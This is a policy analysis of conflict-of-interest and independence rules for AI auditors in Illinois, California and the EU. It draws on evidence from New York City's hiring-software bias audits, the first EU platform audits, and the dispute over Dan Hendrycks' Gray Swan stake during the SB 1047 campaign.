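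Each IVO's required yearly report to the state also covers changes to its governance policies. The funding section would reveal a new investor who owned shares in an AI developer if the IVO considered the investor relevant. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation and covers changes, but the act does not expressly require an IVO to publish a list of its initial funders. Without that list, the changes may be hard to interpret.

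### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for notified bodies, its outside certifiers. *Article 31*, in the European Commission's current text, requires them to be independent of the system's provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Otherwise, a certifier owned by a competitor might delay a product or learn its secrets.

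The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The body may still use systems it needs for its own operations, such as approved recruitment software. It must also avoid any activity that might conflict with its independence, particularly consultancy services. The article does not specify how long a body must wait after advising a company before assessing it.

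Article 31 also requires a notified body to have liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff. The body must be able to judge the work of any outside experts it uses. Illinois, by contrast, accepts experience of contracting with experts as evidence of competence.

The closest European equivalent to the Illinois audit is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit". The auditor may not have sold the platform any other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.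 It may not audit the same platform under the act for more than ten consecutive years. The audit report must include a declaration of interests.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines these other services broadly. Under its preamble, they include advice on internal controls, staff training, and even isolated tests of a platform's moderation system that the platform ordered for internal purposes. It makes an exception for firms that have audited the platform's accounts.

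The platform itself has to check that its auditor is independent before hiring it. It should review past contracts with the firm and put the independence conditions into the new one. This gives the first check to the party with the most to gain from a lenient auditor, but the audit report must include the supporting documents so regulators can examine the choice later. Illinois law requires an auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts but does not require similar documentation of the firm's past contracts.

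### Six auditors under five sets of rules

One example shows the differences. A firm with capable staff wants to audit a large AI developer, and each case changes one fact about the firm. Six months before the audit, the firm's consulting work ended in case (d), and the safety lead left the developer in case (e). For the Digital Services Act, the example assumes that the developer also runs a very large online platform. The AB 1405 column applies to firms that do not use the accountants' exemption.

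| May the firm do the work if ... | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act, Article 31 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) the developer pays it a flat fee? | Yes | Yes, if the fee is reasonable | Yes, at market rates | Yes; no specific rule on fees | Yes |
| (b) it earns more for a pass? | No | Almost certainly not, under the general rule | No | Almost certainly not, under the duty of impartiality | No |
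| (c) it holds the developer's shares? | No | Not if the holding could reasonably impair its independence | Depends on the agency's criteria | No | No |
| (d) it sold the developer safety consulting last year? | Probably, as there is no express ban | Not if it would review its own work | Depends on the agency's criteria | Probably not, though there is no fixed waiting period | Not if the advice concerned the audited matters |
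| (e) it employs the developer's former safety lead? | Yes, but it must disclose any conflict she has if she works on the audit | Yes, but it may not assign her to the audit yet | Depends on the agency's criteria | Probably, with safeguards | Probably, with safeguards |
| (f) the law's sponsor owns it? | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably, unless the sponsor has a stake in the system or competes with its provider | Probably |

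Illinois is strict about auditors owning shares but lenient about their consulting work. A firm could help a developer write its safety framework in 2027 and audit the developer's compliance with it in 2028. If the framework was vague, the firm would be judging the effects of its own drafting. The law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards might prevent this, since accountants' standards also require independence, but an express ban would have been clearer.

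The former safety lead in case (e) could be the most useful person on the team, because she knows where the developer keeps its test results and which safeguards its engineers found inconvenient. But she may be reluctant to criticise her own decisions. AB 1405 deals with this by making her wait a year, although she could still join an audit of matters in which she had no material part.

### An auditor owned by the law's sponsor

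Case (f) has almost the same answer in every column because these rules are about whether an auditor can judge a particular company fairly. A sponsor that owns an auditing firm gains when more companies have to buy audits, but not necessarily from any one company's result.

Some of the wording may be broad enough to cover such a firm. AB 1405 refers to any "other interest or relationship" that would impair objectivity, and SB 813 requires IVOs to manage conflicts that may undermine their "integrity, quality, or independence". A sponsor arguably wants its law to look successful, which might influence its firm's findings. It is hard to say in which direction, because harsh reports could show that the law was necessary and favourable ones could show that it was working. A regulator would find it difficult to prove that the owner's interest had affected any particular audit.

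The agency could more simply ask every IVO applicant who owns and funds it. SB 813 allows the agency to require this in applications but does not oblige it to. AB 1405's list of registration details does not include owners. If a sponsor had owned an IVO from the beginning, the yearly report on funding changes would not show it.

The Illinois law requires a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years, but it has no equivalent requirement for auditors. A sponsor's officer who worked on an audit might have to disclose that role as a personal conflict, but an owner who took no part in the audit would not.

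The EU AI Act comes closest to covering case (f), since it requires certifiers to be independent of the assessed company's competitors as well as the company itself. This rule would bar the sponsor's certifier if a rival AI developer controlled the sponsor. It would not apply if the sponsor were a campaign group with no AI business.

One argument for leaving sponsors out of independence rules is that people who understand AI audits well enough to propose a good law may also be among the few who can carry them out, so excluding them could lower the quality of the work. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and allows it to consult AI auditors about the criteria. The risk of losing expertise is a good reason to let sponsors' affiliates apply, but a weaker reason to let their ownership remain undisclosed.

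### Who could do the work today?

James and Chase Malackowski examined the supply of auditors for Illinois in a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times. They co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the growth of the audit market. But their account of the law's qualification rules is accurate, and they identify three kinds of organisation that might do the audits.

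Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated set of controls, which is what Illinois requires. Some already sell similar audits of technology companies. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, for example, advertises the Act's yearly platform audits. The Malackowskis expect such firms to hire technical staff fairly easily, but to find it harder to combine knowledge of frontier models with a recognised auditing method. An accountant can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework, but it takes a specialist to notice that one of them was run on an older and weaker version of the model.

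Large firms also tend to sell consulting. Illinois has no express rule against combining consulting with auditing, but a firm that also wants to audit platforms in Europe would have to keep its advice to those platforms within the limits of Article 37.

Specialist evaluators can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have less experience of signing a formal opinion on whether a company followed its own procedures. The Malackowskis write that many also have research relationships with the developers they would audit, and that this is the one arrangement Illinois forbids. That overstates the ban, which covers financial interests. A laboratory that receives early access to a model for research does not obviously have a financial interest in the developer, though a large research grant from the developer would be a harder case.

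Stricter rules would exclude more of these evaluators. If Illinois copied the Digital Services Act, a laboratory that had tested a model for a developer's internal use might have to wait a year before auditing that developer. The developer would then have to choose between using the best evaluators before release and keeping them available as auditors. The added independence may justify this, but with few qualified evaluators, people who know less about AI could end up doing the audits.

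Standards bodies write the methods that auditors use. They do not usually audit companies themselves, and would need staff and procedures to do so. A body that did both would also be judging companies against its own standards, and could be slow to recognise that a standard was at fault.

An accounting firm could examine the developer's procedures and sign the report, while a specialist evaluator checks whether the risk assessments make technical sense. The Commission's rules for platform audits allow several firms to divide the work, as long as each is independent and together they have the necessary expertise. The report must state who was responsible for each part. Illinois seems to allow something similar, since an auditor may contract with outside experts.

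Such partnerships would make better use of the available experts but would not increase their number. Many of them have probably worked for a frontier developer, and some may still own shares in it. Few companies are likely to meet the Illinois thresholds at first, though, so a small number of good teams might be enough.

The Malackowskis expect a profession of AI auditors to develop once the law creates a need for it. They draw a comparison with the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they say established independence rules, documented methods and a named partner who signs the audit. Illinois requires the signature and has some of the independence rules, but it has no body that can admit or discipline auditors. In California, the Government Operations Agency will be able to do both.

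A developer could combine the two systems by choosing its Illinois auditor from California's lists, although Illinois does not require it to. The two California acts set later deadlines, but Newsom's executive order of September 2026 requires the IVO criteria by May 2027 and the register by December 2027, shortly before the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028. It is less clear whether AB 1405 would apply to an Illinois audit of a company based in California. The audited controls may also help the company comply with California's SB 53, which could bring the audit under AB 1405. But AB 1405 exempts audits required by other statutes that take effect before it does, so the answer may depend on which of the act's several dates counts.

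## What have audit mandates already in force produced?

The audit requirement in Illinois begins in 2028, so nobody can yet say how well audits of frontier developers work. Two older mandates have produced results. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first yearly compliance audits in late 2024. The European audits are the closer precedent because, like audits of frontier developers, they examine how a large company manages the risks of its own technology.

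### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its implementing rules allow an employer to use certain software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75.

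Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, although it may still break other laws against discrimination.

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the software. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the software's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or qualification, and they may take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

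No public office chooses or approves the auditor. The employer is responsible for having an audit, but the city's rules give an example in which the employer asks the software vendor for one and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The vendor can therefore arrange the audit of its own software and supply the data for it.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios. It does not have to send the audit to the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

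### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

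The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover the way they used it. The rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a program's score as 60% of the decision needs an audit, but one that counts the same program's score as 40% and an interview as 60% does not. Outsiders cannot see those weights, so they cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when they were contacted for the study, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

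In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some of the researchers had ties to civil society groups that commented on the draft rules, so they were not neutral. But the city confirms in its own notice that it changed the definition after public comments "to ensure greater focus", although it later widened another part.

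Some employers may have hidden unfavourable results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. An employer could have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because a low impact ratio might help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a full year at $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In the audits they found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said in the interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Employers withholding bad results would explain this gap, but the gap does not prove that they did.

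### What the posted audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two studies are compatible because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

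In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicant data, which the rules allow when an employer has too little real data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to show little bias whatever the software does, so such an audit reveals almost nothing about the product.

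The city's rules specify the arithmetic in detail but give much less guidance on evidence. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

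Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. One auditor, which they do not name in the text, gave tools "pass" marks, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. Employers may not have posted the audits that contained failures.

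Many employers also seem to have stopped publishing audits after one year. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software, but others replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow changes over time.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and made mistakes when it checked employers.

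RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. These were not proven violations, and 32 companies are a tiny share of the city's employers, but the size of the difference suggests that the department missed problems it could have found.

The department had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. An employer that broke every part of the law was therefore less likely to face enforcement than one that posted a flawed audit.

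Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. They advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Their post is on the blog of DCI, one of the three busiest auditors, which would presumably gain customers from stricter enforcement.

### Platform audits in the European Union

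The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

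According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, whose authors work for KPMG, 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified report in the first round. Each audit covers many duties, though, and the auditors gave negative opinions on only 11% of them, positive opinions with comments on 17%, and positive opinions on 72%.

The duties most like those in frontier safety law concern "systemic risks". They require a platform to assess and reduce the harm it may do to, for example, elections or public health. Only X received a negative opinion on these duties. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, without judging whether it had identified the right risks.

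Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces this caution partly to the audit criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY took its criteria from the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For one duty, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook met the 72-hour target, but not whether the target satisfies the law. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

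Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would reach more subjective results, but he considers this an advantage because it would add another view of what the law requires. The audits at least made some of the companies' definitions public, so regulators and critics can now challenge them.

The auditors also did little testing. EY described inspecting a single submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. All three accounting firms stated in at least some of their reports that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

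*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, interview managers and check controls at one point in time. The EU rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but do not define how much is sufficient.

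An audit that relies on a company's own account of its system can fail when that account is wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok, which tells users why it shows them a video. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never posted a comment, the stated reason was that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who only read TikTok's documents would probably miss this, so Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and recording what the platform shows them.

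Two narrower studies found similar problems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found significant weaknesses in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on influencers' disclosure of paid content and found that auditors documented compliance in very different ways.

### Investigations and the case of X

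Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most disputed duties. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had recommended this approach. Holznagel argues that the law does not allow it, and that an audit is especially useful when regulators already suspect a violation.

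FTI Consulting, which audited X, took a different view and gave opinions on X's risk duties even though the Commission was investigating the company. Some of these opinions were negative. For instance, FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

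X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the same industry group and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert suggests that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The switch alone does not establish X's motive, since the law allows platforms to change auditors and some other EU rules even require it. But a platform can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one without breaking any rule.

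### What changed after the first round

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact and again written by KPMG authors, reports that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of duties in the second round, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. It interprets this as an improvement in compliance. That may be partly true, but four platforms were new to the audits, and X had replaced an auditor that gave negative opinions with one that gave no opinion. Such a replacement can lower the share of negative opinions even if the platform does nothing. Overall results for platforms had changed little, as 19 still received a negative opinion and only two did not.

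Every platform audited in both rounds, except X and AliExpress, kept its auditor. Liberties, a civil rights group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two years and found no meaningful progress in how they dealt with threats to elections.

The criteria are becoming more specific. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, under which platforms can no longer rely only on users to state their own age. Auditors can check this much more easily than the law's general requirement for "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors may use them in the third round of audits, which will also cover a code of conduct on disinformation.

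### What carries over to frontier safety

An Illinois auditor will check a developer against the developer's own safety framework, so it will have much the same problem EY had at Facebook of relying on the company's definitions. European auditors could have questioned those definitions but mostly chose not to. Illinois law makes many of the developer's definitions the standard, so a more ambitious auditor might not help much there.

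New York's trouble with scope is less likely to recur in Illinois, where thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a developer less room to argue that the law does not apply. A developer has more discretion over what it promises in its framework and what it removes from the published report. Employers in New York kept audits off their websites because a critical report could help someone sue, and a developer may use its discretion for the same reason.

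Enforcement should also be easier, because officials will need to check only a handful of developers for missing reports, rather than thousands of employers. Judging the quality of a report will be harder, because a frontier audit will require far more technical knowledge, and New York's department overlooked problems even when enforcing a law built on simple ratios.

So few developers will need audits that a few firms may well do all of them. Europe's experience suggests a danger in this, because auditors across most of the market there followed one industry group's advice. If auditors in Illinois adopted a similar policy, an investigation by the Attorney General could leave the most disputed part of a developer's conduct without an independent opinion.

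### Does a legal duty produce minimal compliance?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do as little as they can, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new auditor laws, worries more about companies that test their models for show, and says strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both views appear in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

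New York's experience seems to support O'Shaughnessy, since some employers met their duty with audits of random numbers. But Local Law 144 set no minimum result, carried low fines and was rarely enforced, so it is a poor test of what a strong law could do.

The Digital Services Act is a better test because the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Most auditors still checked paperwork. Heavy penalties were not enough to produce thorough audits when nobody had specified what a good risk assessment should contain. FTI's audit of X was more demanding under the same law, so the law allowed thorough audits but did not ensure them. X may also have complied less well than other platforms, which would make critical findings more likely with any auditor.

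Neither mandate allows a direct comparison with voluntary audits, which might be more thorough but can be refused by the company. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that leading AI developers rarely commissioned independent audits. When the alternative is no audit, even a minimal one can be useful if published, as with Facebook's 72-hour definition. Bauer-Kahan's argument is most convincing for laws that specify both the evidence an auditor must collect and the penalty for not having an audit.

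## Did SB 1047's co-sponsor have a conflict of interest?

In 2024, Dan Hendrycks campaigned for SB 1047 while leading the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He also owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that made AI security tools. Critics alleged that the bill would create customers for the company. Gray Swan denied that it would sell the audits the bill required, and Hendrycks agreed to give up his shares. The record does not show that his stake influenced the bill.

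### The audit clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of "covered models" to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. A developer that spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model could also be covered.

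The auditor would have checked compliance with the section of the bill that contained the developer's main safety duties. These included writing and following a "safety and security protocol", testing whether the model could cause mass casualties or similar harm, and taking reasonable care to add safeguards.

Illinois's 2026 law has an audit clause very similar to SB 1047's, including the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. SB 1047 was stricter in two ways. The Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted report on request, and auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules would have faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

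SB 1047 was much vaguer about independence. It called for an "independent audit" by a third party that followed "best practices for auditors", and left the details to the Government Operations Agency. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules on the integrity and independence of audits, so the first audits could have taken place before those rules existed. The bill did not forbid auditors and developers from owning shares in each other, ban contingent fees, or restrict auditors whose owners had helped to write the law.

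The bill did restrict financial interests elsewhere. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's audit rules and barred its members from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated.

### Hendrycks and his two organisations

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, published an outline of his plans in mid-2023 and asked the Center and the other future co-sponsors to help develop it. Charities like the Center face limits on lobbying. The Center's lobbying arm is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Fund, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the Center created it partly because Wiener had contacted the Center, and that the Center wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2024).

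Hendrycks was the Center's executive and research director. He posted a detailed defence of the bill online soon after Wiener introduced it, with a link to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged readers to contact their legislators. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it the same day, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin Will SB 1047 Curb AI Innovation*.

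Gray Swan announced itself to the public two weeks later, on 16 July, with two products called Shade and Cygnet. Its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024, in *Fortune*) described the company as a developer of tools for auditing the risks of AI models. Gray Swan had won a UK government contract worth about £129,000, which covered safeguards and the measurement of offensive cyber capabilities.

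### The allegation

Brandon Gorrell made the allegation in Pirate Wires a few days after the launch. One copy of his article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell 2024), is dated 19 June 2024, and another is dated 19 July. The June date cannot be right for the full text, which mentions Hendrycks' testimony on 2 July.

Gorrell argued in Pirate Wires that Gray Swan could profit without becoming an auditor. An accounting firm can check a developer's test results only if someone has run the tests. A tool like Shade could collect the data, and developers might write Gray Swan's services into the safety protocols the bill required.

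Suppose a developer promises to test how easily users can trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. It buys software that attacks the model with thousands of prompts and records how often they succeed. An accounting firm then confirms that the tests took place. Even if the accounting firm has no connection with the bill's sponsors, the software company would have gained a customer because of the law.

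Gorrell also suggested that customers and regulators might prefer Gray Swan because its co-founder had helped draft the rules. He thought its tools could become the standard for judging whether a model was safe, which would give Hendrycks great power over the industry. This last claim is overstated because, although popular software might influence industry practice, the bill also told developers to consider guidance from several public bodies and gave enforcement to the Attorney General.

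Pirate Wires later published two corrections. The article had wrongly said that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would designate the auditors. A June version of the bill gave the office that power, so Gorrell may have relied on an old text. The other correction added a step to the article's account of events, because Calvin told Pirate Wires that the Center had created the Action Fund after Wiener approached the Center about co-sponsoring the bill. Neither correction affects the argument about Gray Swan's tools.

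### What Hendrycks and Gray Swan replied

Hendrycks answered his critics on 17 July, before Gorrell's article appeared. He said that SB 1047 required audits to check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not "was your testing good enough?" He compared the required type to the work of the accounting firm PwC. He added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in any such work there or elsewhere.

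The bill's final text only partly supports his distinction. It required a developer's protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which suits the kind of check an accountant does. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the audits as checks of compliance with these protocols. But the audits also covered the bill's other safety duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care" in testing. An auditor could hardly judge that without considering whether the developer's tests were any good.

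Gorrell objected to Hendrycks' reply because a company can change its plans, so a statement of intent does not rule out future audits. Gorrell also argued that even if Gray Swan never sold an audit, it could still sell tools to the companies that needed one.

Gray Swan (2024) answered the first objection on 25 July, saying more firmly that it was not and "will not be an AI compliance auditing company". It took no position on SB 1047 and said its products would not be designed to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also said its business model did not depend on the bill, because it wanted to serve AI developers of every size.

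This was only a promise, and it did not fully answer the second objection, because a developer could use a general security tool to meet a legal duty even if the tool's maker had designed it for something else. The statement about the business model was more relevant, since a company that sells to thousands of ordinary AI developers has less need for a law that covers a handful of large ones.

### What the divestment changed

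In the same statement, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire financial stake and would remain as an unpaid adviser. The company said this was to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and did not concede that he had an actual one.

Without shares, Hendrycks would not profit directly if SB 1047 made Gray Swan more valuable. The timing was useful because he announced his decision about a month before the legislature passed the bill in late August. But Gray Swan did not disclose the date, price or recipient of the transfer. He would have kept some of the gain if he had sold the shares at a price that reflected buyers' hopes for the bill, but none if he had returned them to the company.

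There is some evidence that he went through with it. In November 2024, when he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI for $12 a year, he told Goldman that, "as with other advisory roles", he had no equity. If he was still advising Gray Swan, his statement implies that he had no equity there either, but we have only his word for this.

Hendrycks could still help Gray Swan as an adviser, and its remaining owners could still profit from the bill. An unpaid adviser may want a company to succeed because he believes in its products or likes the people who run it, but this is a much weaker interest than owning shares. The statement also did not rule out him accepting shares again.

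The divestment also could not undo any conflict of interest he had while campaigning for the bill before 25 July, including when he testified three weeks before divesting.

### His role, his stake and whether he disclosed it

Hendrycks' organisation helped to draft SB 1047, but the extent of its role is disputed. Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said that the Fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Both could be true, since a senator can decide what goes into a bill while someone else supplies most of the wording.

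Goldman reported that Hendrycks played a big role in the drafting. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the three co-sponsors with many of the details. For example, it attributes the plan for a public computing cluster to Economic Security California Action's parent project rather than to the Center. None of these accounts identifies the clauses that Hendrycks worked on.

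Gray Swan confirmed Hendrycks's financial stake when it announced his divestment, but the stake's value is unknown. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in AI company shares because of the controversy, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million referred to shares in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Turning them down would suggest that money was not his main motive, but it does not settle whether he had a conflict.

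It is also unknown whether he disclosed his stake in time. The public could not easily have learned of it before Gray Swan's launch, two weeks after he testified. Pirate Wires and Gray Swan do not report whether he had told Wiener or the committee privately, and the bill analyses would not necessarily have mentioned it if he had. If they knew, they could have considered his stake when weighing his advice on audits and testing.

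The bill's opponents also had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, invests in AI companies. But its business was public knowledge, so legislators could see why it might oppose the bill. They were less likely to recognise a financial interest in a company that had not yet been announced.

### Would the bill have created demand for Gray Swan's tools?

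This is the most disputed part of the allegation, and Gorrell's case is stronger if it rests on the bill's testing duties rather than its audit clause. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep enough detail about the tests for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, and had to review all these measures every year. Gray Swan's tools might have helped with several of these duties even without an audit requirement.

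However, the bill did not require developers to buy tools from anyone. A company that can spend $100 million training a model can probably build its own tests, and would know the model better than a supplier would. In a June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, the bill might have added little to their spending. The committee also wrote that the bill dealt with models so advanced that none were yet known to exist, so any extra sales might not have come soon.

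Even a few customers could matter to a start-up, though. One contract with a large AI company might have been worth many times what the UK government was paying, and a legal duty to test would have given its sales team a good argument.

Hendrycks therefore had at least a potential conflict of interest until July 2024. It would have become an actual conflict if Gray Swan had set out to sell its tools for compliance with the bill while he was still promoting the bill. Gray Swan denied any such plan, and Gorrell showed only that the tools seemed suitable for that use. Hendrycks also had an apparent conflict, which Gray Swan effectively accepted by giving appearances as the reason for the divestment.

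### Did the stake affect the bill's text?

If Hendrycks had shaped the bill to benefit Gray Swan, the audit requirement would be the obvious place to look for evidence. The requirement changed considerably during 2024.

| Version of SB 1047 | Were outside audits compulsory? | How would the state control auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | No; developers would conduct audits "as appropriate" | The Frontier Model Division would accredit outside certifiers |
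| June 2024, with the Assembly committee's proposed amendments | Yes, from 2028; developers would need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model | The Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors |
| August 2024, as passed | Yes, every year from 2026 | No accreditation, but binding audit rules due by 2027 |

The Action Fund was already a co-sponsor at the time of the March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee described. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed compulsory audits among its own amendments. This makes it less likely that Hendrycks wrote the audit requirement to create a market, because he could have asked for it from the start. But the committee's list doesn't show who first suggested the change. Sponsors can discuss amendments with committee staff, and the March version already provided for outside certifiers.

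Some later changes would have helped companies that sold audits or testing tools. Starting the audits two years earlier would have brought them customers sooner, and dropping accreditation would have made it easier for new auditing firms to enter the market.

Another amendment reduced the pressure on developers to buy audits or compliance tools. According to Brookings, this was the most significant amendment, and it let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for this. Under the final wording, a developer that skipped its audit would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the Attorney General could apparently still have asked a court to order it to comply. A co-sponsor intent on selling compliance tools would have had good reason to resist this amendment.

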